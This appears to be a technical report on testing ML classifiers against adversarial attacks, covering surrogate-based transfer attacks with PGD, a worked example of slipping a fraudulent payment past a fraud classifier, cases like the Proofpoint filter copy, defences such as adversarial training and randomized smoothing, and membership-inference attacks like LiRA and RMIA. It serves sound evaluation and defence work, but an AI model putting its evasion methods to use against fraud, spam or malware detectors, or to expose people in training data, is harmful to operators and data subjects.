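A fraudster who has copied the payment classifier still has to find a payment that the company will wrongly approve. Searching on the copy is private and free, but it only helps if a payment that fools the copy also fools the original. Testers measure how often this happens by altering inputs until a surrogate, such as a copy, misjudges them, then sending them to the target and counting its errors. Published success rates range from under 1% to over 95%, partly because the tests differ in how much an input may be altered and in how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

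### Why small changes add up

Suppose the company has rescaled its 20 features so that every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5. For one fraudulent payment, the sum w·x + b, called the log-odds of fraud, is 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. The fraudster can change each feature by at most e = 0.2.

The most effective change lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.2 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.2. Each of the 20 changes takes 0.1 off the log-odds, and together they take off 2.0:

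drop in log-odds = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₀|) = 0.2 × 20 × 0.5 = 2.0

The log-odds fall from 1.5 to −0.5, which lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.38. The payment passes, although no single feature has changed much.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the fraudster tosses a coin for the direction of each change, the log-odds typically move by about 0.45, and only about one combination in 5,000 gets the payment through. When all the weights have the same size, the best change moves the log-odds √d times as far as a typical random one, where d is the number of features. That is 4.5 times as far for 20 features and 388 times as far for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers. A classifier can therefore classify inputs with random noise accurately and still get one wrong after a much smaller change chosen by an attacker.

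The fraudster used only the signs of the weights, so a rough copy would have been enough. A copy with two of the 20 signs wrong still produces a drop of 1.6, and the payment passes, but with three wrong the drop is 1.4 and the payment stays flagged.

### Altering inputs to a neural network

In a neural network, a feature that raises the score of one input may lower the score of another, so the attacker has to work out the directions separately for each input. The surrogate's gradient supplies them. It gives, for every feature, how fast the penalty for the correct label grows as that feature increases. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one update:

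x ← clip(x + α · sign(gradient of the penalty at x))

Every feature moves by a small step α in the direction that makes the correct answer less likely. Clipping then pulls back any feature that has moved more than a limit ε from its original value, or out of its valid range. The attacker recomputes the gradient and repeats. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setting of ten steps, each a quarter of the limit. For photographs, researchers usually state the limit in brightness levels. A limit of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 increments between darkest and brightest.

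An attack that fools the surrogate more often can transfer less well. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, altered 1,000 images using a ResNet-50 image classifier and tried them on other networks. A single large step fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. Ten small steps fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, presumably because the changes fitted the surrogate too closely. Averaging each gradient with the earlier ones raised the figure for VGG-16 to 57.9%. Searching for changes that still work when the image is altered slightly further raised it to 87.8%. A tester who tries only plain PGD may conclude that a target is safe when a slightly different attack would have fooled it.

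### Counting successes

The tester should begin with inputs that the target classifies correctly and that an attacker would want it to get wrong. For the fraud company, these are fraudulent payments that the target currently flags. Otherwise, mistakes the target would have made anyway count as successful attacks. In the tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, one robust network misclassified about 40% to 50% of images under many different attacks. The error rate barely depended on the attack, so the network would probably have made many of these mistakes without one.

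Next, the tester uses a surrogate to alter each input within a fixed limit, then sends the altered input to the target once. As a control, the tester also sends versions of the same inputs with random changes of the same size. If the changes made with the surrogate cause errors on 30% of inputs and the random ones on 25%, the surrogate has contributed little, and the classifier's main problem is sensitivity to noise. The control takes as many queries as the attack and no other work, yet published tests often omit it.

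The first well-known test of this kind on commercial services lacked it too. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked models that they had trained in their own accounts at MetaMind, Amazon and Google to read handwritten digits, using only the labels the models returned. To limit the number of queries, they started with about 100 images, had the target label them and trained a surrogate on the result. In each further round, they doubled the set by adding a copy of each image shifted a little in the direction to which the surrogate was most sensitive, had the target label the new images and trained the surrogate again.

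Six rounds starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad took 6,400 queries, which would cost $3.20 at the fraud company's price. The surrogate classified only 67% of real test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the images altered using it fooled MetaMind's model. Starting from 150 standard test images instead raised this to 84.24%. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of images altered using a logistic regression surrogate trained with 800 queries, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Choosing the queries more efficiently raised Google's error rate to 97.72% with 2,000 queries.

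In another test, on traffic signs, misleading inputs made using a surrogate with 60% accuracy fooled the original as well as those made using one with 71% accuracy. An operator therefore can't assume that a copy is harmless just because its accuracy is mediocre.

These results established that the attack was practical, but the percentages need careful interpretation. Each pixel could change by as much as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 limit common today, though people could still read the digits. The 96.19% also includes digits that Amazon's model misread even when they were unaltered, about 8% of the total.

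### Which surrogates transfer

The choice of surrogate can change a test's result more than any other decision the tester makes. The most systematic evidence comes from deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of earlier training (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five collections of fake images. They used each detector to alter 2,000 fakes, within a limit of 8/255, and tested the altered images on the other 59, giving 3,540 pairs of source and target.

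Mamede and colleagues did this with AutoAttack, a standard battery of methods, and CW-EOT, which looks for changes that survive small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both attacks fooled the detector they were made on more than 99% of the time. To isolate the effect of each shared property, they compared pairs of detectors that were alike in the other respects. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of fakes that passed as real.

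| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Earlier training | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Collection of fake images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of design only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

An operator who keeps the network design secret therefore gains some protection against the first attack and less against the second. The effect of earlier training is a problem for operators because many of them build on the same few public networks, which an attacker can also download. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a network fine-tuned for a new task keeps the original network's sensitivities.

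Averaged over all surrogates, AutoAttack fooled a target on 7.21% of fakes and CW-EOT on 19.52%. A tester with one badly matched surrogate could easily get a low figure and declare the detector robust. Mamede and colleagues therefore also measured how many fakes got through when the attacker had a pool of surrogates and only the best altered version of each image counted. Even after they excluded every surrogate that had the target's design or whose training set included all of the target's fakes, an average of 64.48% got through.

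That number is an upper bound. For most targets, the restricted pool holds 30 surrogates, so two attacks produce 60 altered versions of each image, and only one has to fool the target. The figure applies to an attacker who can keep uploading versions until one passes. An attacker who gets a single attempt and doesn't know which surrogate suits the target should expect a figure closer to 7% or 20%. Many of the detectors were also mediocre. On a mixture of all kinds of fakes, they ranked a fake above a real image only 75% of the time, and better detectors might resist more. A useful report would give the average over surrogates, the result for the best single surrogate, and the result for the whole pool with the number of attempts it assumes.

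### Whether robust surrogates transfer better

A robust model is one trained to withstand adversarial examples. Two papers from late 2025 disagree about whether attackers should use such models as surrogates.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, concluded that attackers should use robust surrogates whatever the target. They altered 2,000 photographs using eight surrogates, four ordinary and four robust, and tested them on 16 larger networks. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models and concluded that attackers do best with ordinary surrogates against ordinary targets and robust surrogates against robust ones. The table shows how often the targets misclassified ImageNet photographs. For Fenaux and colleagues, it uses the robust surrogate of median strength.

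| Target | Surrogate | Awad and colleagues, limit 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 67.1% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 73.4% | 32.4% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 51.9% | 30.0% |
| Robust | Robust | 86.8% | 32.6% |

Both papers find that robust surrogates work better than ordinary ones against robust targets. The effect in the last column looks tiny because the robust targets already misclassified 28.3% of unaltered photographs. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an ordinary surrogate raised the error rate of robust targets by 4.6 percentage points, and the best attack with a robust surrogate raised it by 17.2. Benchmarks that use only ordinary surrogates therefore make defended models look more robust than they are.

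The studies disagree mainly about ordinary targets, and the size of the changes probably explains much of the disagreement. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found a similar split. With a limit of 16/255, PGD on a robust surrogate fooled ordinary networks on 78.5% of images, compared with 6.2% for an ordinary surrogate. With a limit of 4/255, changes made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on only 5.6% of images, even though the two had the same design. They argue that large changes damage the picture so that any network does worse, but this can't be the whole explanation, because equally large changes made on the ordinary surrogate did little harm. Changes made on a robust surrogate may damage the parts of a picture that all networks rely on. Awad and colleagues found some support for this when they mapped which pixels mattered to each model. In a picture of an ostrich, the robust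 models relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary ones relied more on feathers and background.

The robust surrogates also differed in strength. Awad and colleagues trained theirs against changes of at most 2/255, whereas Fenaux and colleagues took theirs from RobustBench, a public benchmark that tests ImageNet models at 4/255. A surrogate trained against smaller changes may still share many weaknesses with ordinary networks. The results for LGV, one of the nine attacks, fit this explanation. LGV trains the surrogate further before using it, which may reduce its robustness, and it was by far the best attack from robust surrogates on ordinary targets. But neither paper varies both the strength of the training and the size of the attack's changes, so the explanation is still a guess. Awad and colleagues' result is also narrower because they used only one attack.

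For changes too small to be noticed, the evidence favours Fenaux and colleagues. A tester who doesn't know how the attacker will choose a surrogate should include both kinds, and should base the limit on the size of changes on what the attacker could do without being caught rather than on the field's usual limit.

### Attacks that need no copy

An attacker can also search on the target itself. Methods that use only labels commonly start from a heavily altered input that the target already misclassifies. They then move it back towards the original, querying the target at each step to check that the answer is still wrong. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, compared several such methods, allowing about 500 queries per photograph. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the four established methods in their label-only test succeeded on all 100 photographs, but the changes were large.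 The largest change to any colour value in a photograph averaged 46 levels out of 255 with the best of the four and about 140 with the worst.

Chistyakova and Pautov's method combines queries with a surrogate. It trains a small network on 300 images close to the one under attack, labelled by the target, and alters the image to fool that network. If the altered image doesn't fool the target, it is added to the training data and the search continues in a smaller region. This brought the largest change down to 39 levels with about the same number of queries. They prove that the method must succeed within a fixed number of rounds, but the proof assumes, among other things, that every round finds an adversarial example for the surrogate, which is not guaranteed in advance. A change of 39 levels is nearly five times the usual limit of 8, so people might notice it even though the attack's success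 rate is 100%.

Building a surrogate takes a fixed number of queries, after which the attacker can alter any number of inputs without sending more, whereas a direct search takes several hundred queries for every input. If a surrogate took 6,400 queries and a direct search took 500 per input, the surrogate would need fewer queries in total from the thirteenth input on, provided that the inputs altered on it also fooled the target. A direct search also sends hundreds of near-identical inputs, which an operator can spot or cut off with a query limit. An attacker who uses a public model as the surrogate sends the target nothing until the final attempt.

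Mimicry, making a harmful input resemble one that the classifier accepts, may not require a copy of the classifier or a long search. Suppose an honest payment has log-odds of −2 and the fraudster's payment has log-odds of 1.5. If the fraudster moves every feature 43% of the way towards the honest payment, the log-odds fall to zero, whatever the weights are. A fraudster who doesn't know the weights can't tell that 43% is enough, but can move the features further to be safe or try a few payments.

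*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers fooled the commercial antivirus engine Cylance in a similar way. They appended harmless code from an online gaming repository to otherwise unchanged ransomware, and the engine classified the result as benign. A test should include mimicry of this kind for comparison. If the mimicry succeeds as often as the attack through a surrogate, the operator has little to gain from preventing copies.

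### What attackers do in practice

The best-known use of a copy against a live product was an attack on an email filter sold by Proofpoint. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, so recipients could collect messages along with their scores. Two security researchers used this data to train a copy of the underlying model. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the researchers then attacked the copy offline by brute force, trying variations until they understood what it let through, and wrote emails that got past the real filter. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw as CVE-2019-20634, which Siva Kumar and colleagues call the first entry for an exploited vulnerability in a machine learning system.

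Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues have argued that real attackers seldom compute gradients, because simpler tricks work well enough. The known cases support this. The man who got past ID.me wore wigs, the researchers who fooled Cylance appended existing code, and even the Proofpoint researchers, who had a copy, searched it by brute force. The evidence is thin, though, and biased towards crude methods, because it comes from researchers who publish their work and prosecutors who describe the people they catch. Someone who gets carefully computed emails past a filter has every reason not to reveal it.

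The Proofpoint case also shows that a copy can be useful to someone who never computes a gradient, because it let the researchers make any number of attempts that Proofpoint could not see. A realistic test should therefore have the tester attack the copy with a simple search as well as with PGD. If the simple search works nearly as well, the operator should assume that people with little expertise can also fool the original.

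### Changes that must work outside the computer

Most of the tests so far let the attacker change every number that describes an input, which real attackers can rarely do. If the fraudster controls only 8 of the 20 features, changing each by 0.2 lowers the log-odds from 1.5 to 0.7. The score is then 0.67, and the payment stays flagged. To get it through, the fraudster would have to change each of the 8 features by more than 0.375.

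*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) built this restriction into a test of programs that look for attacks in network traffic. One of the data sets describes each connection by 41 features. Li judged that an attacker directly controls 20 of them, such as the number of bytes sent. Nine others, such as the number of recent connections to the same service, respond only to sustained changes in behaviour, and 12 depend on the other end of the connection or the network. The attack altered only the directly controlled features, using a surrogate made of decision trees. Such a model has no gradient, so Li estimated one by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the score changed.

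The altered records still fooled seven classifiers built on large language models, but the results varied widely between data sets. The language models were 7.2 times as vulnerable as a conventional tree-based classifier on one data set, while on another the conventional classifier was 1.4 times as vulnerable as the language models. Li notes that the altered records might not describe traffic that could exist. The attack could set a fractional number of packets, or change the number of bytes without changing the average packet size to match. Nobody checked whether the altered connections would still have done any damage.

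For a malicious file, the equivalent check is to run the altered version on an isolated machine and see whether it does what it did before. Biggio and colleagues partly avoided the problem by only adding keywords to their PDF files, since removing parts can break a file. A tester who skips this check is measuring how easily the classifier misjudges lists of numbers, some of which describe files that don't work.

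An altered road sign has to fool a camera from different distances and angles and in changing light. An attacker can average the gradient over many random versions of the picture, so that the final change works for most of them. CW-EOT, the second attack on the deepfake detectors, does this for rotations of up to 3 degrees, shifts and changes of scale of up to 3%, and slight noise. It transferred better than AutoAttack by 12.3 points on average, so preparing for disturbance may also help against unfamiliar models. But those disturbances are far milder than the ones a moving car's camera is exposed to, and Mamede and colleagues tested image files rather than printed pictures. Papernot and colleagues likewise altered a digital photograph of a stop sign, which one network then classified as a yield sign. A tester has to print the sign, put it up and photograph it under the conditions in question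 before claiming that it would fool a car.

### Adversarial training

The most effective practical defence is to train the classifier on adversarial examples. Instead of minimising the average penalty on the training data as it stands, the training program looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average penalty after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the limit ε:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of penalty(x + δ, y; θ) ]

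For each batch of examples, the program alters the examples with PGD against the current parameters, then updates the parameters on the altered examples. The repeated attacks make training take several times as much computation. Faster variants, including the one Awad and colleagues used, use the same computation to alter the examples and update the parameters.

Adversarially trained models still fail fairly often. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked four of them from RobustBench with full access and a perturbation limit of 4/255, using photographs that the models had classified correctly. Ten steps of PGD fooled the weakest model on 42.0% of photographs and the strongest, a model from 2025, on 14.2%, compared with essentially all of them for an ordinary network. This is a fairly mild attack, so the true failure rates are higher. Photographs altered to fool one of the four models fooled the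 others only 5.8% of the time on average.

Robustness also falls quickly beyond the limit used in training. A DenseNet201 that Awad and colleagues trained against changes of 2/255 got 64.9% of unaltered photographs right. Under PGD it got 35.3% right at 2/255, 15.4% at 4/255 and 9.7% at 5/255. The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The defended models that Fenaux and colleagues used as targets averaged 87.7% on CIFAR-10, and the undefended ones averaged 94.0%. On ImageNet the averages were 71.7% and 75.8%. For a fraud-detection company, six more mistakes in every hundred payments could easily cost more than the attacks the defence prevents.

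### Certified robustness

Adversarial training offers no guarantee that a better attack won't succeed. Certified methods do, within limits. The most widely used, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can alter the mix of answers only slightly, so a large majority cannot flip. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, the answer is certain to stay the same for every change shorter than

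R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features. Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label. The operator can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives R = 0.62.

Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 photograph by a single brightness level gives a change of length 1.52, which is well outside the guarantee. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a length of about 12. The certificate is useful against changes confined to a few pixels or features, but it does not show whether larger changes succeed.

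It also requires the operator to run the classifier 1,000 times for every input, and the noise makes the classifier less accurate. Chistyakova and Pautov expect these drawbacks to deter developers of medical diagnosis systems and of services that label harmful content.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Some defences only make the attack harder to compute. If small changes to the input no longer affect the score, the gradient is close to zero and PGD can't use it to find adversarial examples. The examples still exist, however, and an attacker can find them on an undefended surrogate. Papernot and colleagues showed this with a digit classifier that they had adversarially trained with changes of 0.15 and then attacked with changes of 0.3. A one-step attack on the classifier itself succeeded on 10.1% of images, while images made on a surrogate succeeded on 38.5%. When they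 trained with changes of 0.3, the figures fell to 0.9% and 1.3%. They also found that defensive distillation, which smooths a network's outputs, stopped the direct attack but not the attack through a surrogate.

Full access to the target should never make an attack less successful. If inputs made on a surrogate fool the target more often than inputs made on the target itself, the direct attack is broken, and its low success rate can't be used to judge the defence.

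An attack on a purifier can succeed much more often if it takes the purifier into account. A purifier cleans each image before the classifier sees it, for instance by blurring it, compressing it or having a generative model redraw it. In tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, ordinary iterated attacks with a limit of 16/255 got past DiffPure, a well-known purifier that redraws images, on only 8.7% of images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues included a purifier in the attack itself. Computing gradients through the slow generative models takes a lot of memory, so they used a fast one that redraws the image in three steps, and averaged over its randomness. With a limit of only 4/255, the resulting images got past eight other purifiers, including DiffPure, 80.4% of the time on average. They assumed that the attacker had the exact classifier behind the purifier, so an attacker who had to copy the classifier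 as well would do worse. But a purifier that fails under this assumption adds little protection of its own.

Hiding whether a classifier is defended gave little protection against such attacks in a study by Fenaux and colleagues. The study treated the choice of surrogate and target as a game in which the attacker either knows or does not know whether the target is defended. Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and data set, but never lowered the error rate by more than 1.04 points. The game covers only whether a defence exists, and hiding the defence's details may help more. But details leak through staff, documentation and published research, and an operator who has tested only against an uninformed attacker won't know how much protection remains once that happens.

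## Measuring what a classifier reveals about its training data

In the deepfake tests, surrogates trained on the same collection of fakes as their target fooled it 3 to 19 percentage points more often. An attacker who learns what data the operator used can therefore prepare better attacks. This knowledge can also harm the people in the data, even if nobody uses it to deceive the classifier. A tester measures the leak by training a classifier on known records and counting how often an attacker's conclusions about them are correct. The result is easy to misread, because an attack can be right 60% of the time without identifying any training record with confidence.

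### What an attacker may want to know

In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker knows most things about a person and tries to infer the rest, such as a diagnosis. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn something about the data set as a whole. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on bitcoin logs, which can reveal whether the machines that produced the logs had patches against two well-known processor flaws. In data reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the contents of a training record. It is often confused with model inversion, in which the attacker looks for features that the classifier associates with a class or a person.

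Kiribuchi and colleagues list these attacks separately, which is more useful to a tester than NIST's broader categories because each attack needs its own measure of success.

An attacker who wants to mislead a classifier gains most from reconstruction and property inference. Reconstructed records can be added directly to a surrogate's training set, and a fraudster who learns that most of the training payments came from one country knows what kind of data to collect. Membership and attribute inference are mainly harmful in themselves. Knowing that one record was in the training set adds almost nothing to a surrogate, although someone who planted records could use membership inference to check that the operator had trained on them.

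Testers still spend most of their effort on membership, meaning whether a given record was in the training data, partly because the right answer is always yes or no. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls membership the most general form of leakage. An attacker who extracts a complete training record also learns that it was a member, so a classifier that withstood every possible membership test would also withstand extraction.

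### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker, and a tester can play both roles. The challenger trains a classifier on records drawn at random from a population, then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the challenger picks a record from the training data. If it lands tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population. The attacker receives the record and its correct label, may query the classifier and draw other records from the population, and then answers "member" or "non-member".

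After many rounds, the tester calculates the true-positive rate, which is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members. Most attacks produce a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, so the attacker can lower the false-positive rate by requiring a higher score before calling something a member, but this also misses more members.

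The attacker in this game can query the classifier but never sees its parameters. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced lawyers to techniques that reconstruct private training data. Query access is enough for such an attack, although a legal reader could easily suppose that the attacker needs the full model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the classifier's loss on a record is the best single predictor of membership. An operator who tests a classifier should still use its internals, because they can improve detection. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) altered each candidate image to exaggerate how the network's inner layers respond to it, which substantially improved existing detectors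 at low false-positive rates.

### Loss thresholds and shadow models

Training lowers the penalty, or loss, on the training records, so a low loss suggests that a record was among them. The simplest attack computes a record's loss and labels the record a member if the loss is below a threshold. It takes one query and no extra models. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* found that this attack came surprisingly close to the accuracy of a much more elaborate method.

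The elaborate method uses shadow models, which Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). A shadow model is a classifier that the attacker trains on similar data to resemble the target. The attacker knows which records went into it, and so can collect its outputs on members and on non-members. The attacker then trains another classifier to tell these two groups of outputs apart and applies it to the target's outputs. The original attack used 10 to 100 shadow models. *ML-Leaks* (2018) reduced this to one and did not require the attacker to know the target's structure. Its first version still needed data from the same source as the target's training data, but a second version used data from a different source.

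Neither method accounts for some records being easier to classify than others. A routine grocery payment gets a low penalty whether or not the company trained on it. A strange payment may get a high penalty even if the company did train on it, though a lower one than if it hadn't.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by asking how the target's score for a record compares with the scores that the same record gets from models trained with it and without it. Their method is called LiRA, for likelihood-ratio attack. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record, and converts the probability p that each gives to the correct label into log-odds, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds follow a bell curve fairly closely, so the attacker needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each half. The test statistic is

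Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out)

where N is the height of the bell curve at the target's φ. A large Λ is evidence of membership.

Suppose the fraud company has replaced its logistic model with a large neural network, and an attacker wants to know whether two payments were in the training data. Payment A is unusual. Its log-odds average 3.0 in shadow models trained with it and 1.0 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both groups. The target model gives it 2.8, so the likelihood ratio is e^2.5, or about 12, which is substantial evidence that A was in the training data. Payment B is routine. Its log-odds average 5.0 in models trained with it and 4.9 in those trained without it, and the target gives it 5.0, for a ratio of 1.01. An attacker using a loss threshold would judge B more likely to be a member because its loss is lower, even though the target's output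 is almost no evidence of whether B was in the training data.

This attack would have worked poorly on the company's original model. The model had 21 parameters fitted to 100,000 payments, so leaving out one typical payment would change the weights far less than drawing a different sample would. The two bell curves would therefore almost coincide for nearly every record.

To train models with each candidate record, the attacker must know the candidates beforehand. The offline version of LiRA uses only models trained without the record and measures how unusual the target's score would be for a record outside its training data. The target's score of 2.8 for payment A is 2.25 standard deviations above these models' mean of 1.0, and about 1.2% of such models would score it that high.

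Queries cost little. Jebreel and Sánchez used one query for each record in a table of purchases and 18 slightly shifted or mirrored versions for each image. At the fraud company's price, testing 10,000 payments would cost $5. Training the shadow models costs more. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most data sets. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, at 142 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about $285 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

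### Fewer models

LiRA estimates four numbers for every record, and the estimates are poor when the attacker has only a few shadow models. With eight, each standard deviation is based on about four observations. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) presents an attack called RMIA, which avoids estimating standard deviations by comparing the record with other records. For payment A, the target's probability for the correct label is 0.94, compared with about 0.73 in models trained without A, a ratio of 1.29. The attacker computes the same ratio for a few thousand random payments. If A's ratio is higher than 98% of theirs, the attacker has reason to think that it is not due to chance.

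Using one extra model as a reference, RMIA identified 1.19% of the members of a CIFAR-10 training set at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, while offline LiRA identified 0.48%. RMIA also worked when its reference models were trained on a different image collection, so an attacker could use existing models instead of training new ones.

The choice between RMIA and LiRA should depend on how many shadow models the attacker can train, although Zarifzadeh and colleagues conclude that RMIA is better at any budget. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) shows that the two attacks are ends of one family of tests, which differ in how many numbers they estimate per record. In its experiments on 12 combinations of data and network, RMIA, which estimates fewer, generally won with 8 shadow models and LiRA with 254. The order reversed at around 32 to 64 models. Du and colleagues also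 found LiRA well ahead of RMIA when the attacker knows the candidate records beforehand and can train hundreds of models.

Du and colleagues' imitative attack, IMIA, is the best method so far by their own tests. Ordinary shadow models imitate the target only loosely and vary considerably. IMIA first trains a surrogate to reproduce the target's scores on the attacker's own data, giving most weight to the correct class and its closest rival. The surrogate's scores then approximate those the target gives to records it was not trained on. Next, the attacker continues training the same surrogate on selected records to measure how training on a record changes its score. Ten such surrogates are enough, because they all start close to the target.

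The table gives Du and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10. The last two columns show the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | Data the attacker needs | GPU-hours | Candidates unknown beforehand | Candidates known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | The record and its label | Almost none | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| RMIA | Also similar data | 80 | 0.83% | 0.64% |
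| LiRA | Also similar data | 142 | 0.94% | 2.60% |
| IMIA | Also similar data, with the target's scores for it | 7 | 3.42% | 3.61% |

In a separate test by Carlini and colleagues, Shokri and colleagues' original attack found 0.3% of the training examples. IMIA needs the target classifier to return a probability for every class, so hiding those probabilities would block this form of the attack. Some attacks use only the predicted labels, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether they work at low false-positive rates.

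### Why average accuracy misleads

Early papers reported how often an attack was right when half of the candidates were members. By that measure, the loss threshold was 60% accurate against a CIFAR-10 classifier that Carlini and colleagues had trained with the usual precautions against overfitting (fitting the training records much better than new ones). Yet the attack found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack was most confident of membership, only 48% were members. Its accuracy came from the images with high loss, and the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. An attack that reliably identifies only non-members does not help somebody who wants to expose the participants in a medical study.

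Accuracy can be just as misleading when it is low. An attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else is about 50% accurate, but it completely exposes the people it identifies.

Even a low false-positive rate can be too high if few candidates are members. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidates, of whom 100 are members, and an attack with 5% true positives at 0.1% false positives. It correctly identifies 5 of the 100 members. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,900 non-members, or about 10 people. Two-thirds of the people on the attacker's list were never in the data. The share of flagged records that really are members is called precision:

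precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the share of candidates who are members, TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. In the example, precision is 34%. If half of the 10,000 candidates were members, the same attack would produce 250 hits and 5 false alarms, for a precision of 98%. To reach 95% precision when 1% of candidates are members, the attacker would need a false-positive rate below about 1 in 38,000. A tester would need a very large number of non-members to check a rate this low.

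Jebreel and Sánchez re-tested LiRA on CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in three ways: as in the original LiRA experiments, with stronger measures against overfitting, and with those measures on a network already trained on other photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 10.3% of the training images in the first case, 2.7% in the second and 0.5% in the third. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% in the first case to 94.1% in the second and 97.0% in the third.

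Jebreel and Sánchez also didn't let the attacker set the threshold from the target's scores for known members, as most studies do. A real attacker can't see those scores and has to take a threshold from the shadow models. On the classifiers in the second group, a threshold meant to give 0.001% false positives gave 0.033% on average, with wide variation. Precision averaged 91% when 10% of candidates were members and 67% when 1% were. When they repeated the training with a different random seed, the records that LiRA flagged also changed a good deal, so an operator can't tell from a single run which people need protection.

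An operator can get a first estimate of how much a classifier reveals without running an attack, by dividing its average loss on new records by its average loss on training records. This ratio was 71 for the first group of classifiers, 1.9 for the second and 1.4 for the third, and it was higher where LiRA was more successful. The gap in accuracy was a much weaker warning sign, because it looks modest even for the first group, which scored 99.9% on training images and 93.6% on new ones.

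In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) call membership inference a weak threat under realistic conditions. They checked 61 results from 13 published attacks on various data sets. Only 16 results had a precision of at least 95% when 10% of candidates were members. No attack reached that precision with moderate computation against a classifier that was both competitive and not markedly overfitted.

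The review argues persuasively that the published evidence is weak, but it overstates two points. It treats any attack that needs two or more extra models as expensive and describes LiRA as unaffordable in most realistic scenarios, yet IMIA's seven GPU-hours cost about $14 at the price assumed above, at least for small images. The review also argues that an attacker can never be certain of a person's hidden attribute unless the training data cover the whole population, in which case everybody's membership is already known. That argument doesn't apply to patients in a study of a rare disease, whose membership is itself the secret. Jebreel and colleagues accept that less certain inferences can still provide leads, and an insurer or a blackmailer might be content with a precision of 67%.

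### Tests that measure the wrong difference

The game works only if members and non-members come from the same population. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers argued over whether tests on large language models met this condition. Outsiders can't retrain such a model with and without a given text, so some testers used older texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members. A text that mentions a recent election can then be identified as a non-member without querying the model, so the attacks' apparent success may have come from differences in date rather than from anything the model revealed.

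Duan and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on large language models did barely better than guessing when members and non-members of the training data came from the same source. They attributed the attacks' apparent successes to differences between the two groups. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) then separated members from non-members in several published test sets better than the best attacks had, without looking at the models under attack. This invalidated the tests but did not prove that large models leak nothing. Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained their own reference models so that they could choose the members at random, and found that LiRA had modest success on language models.

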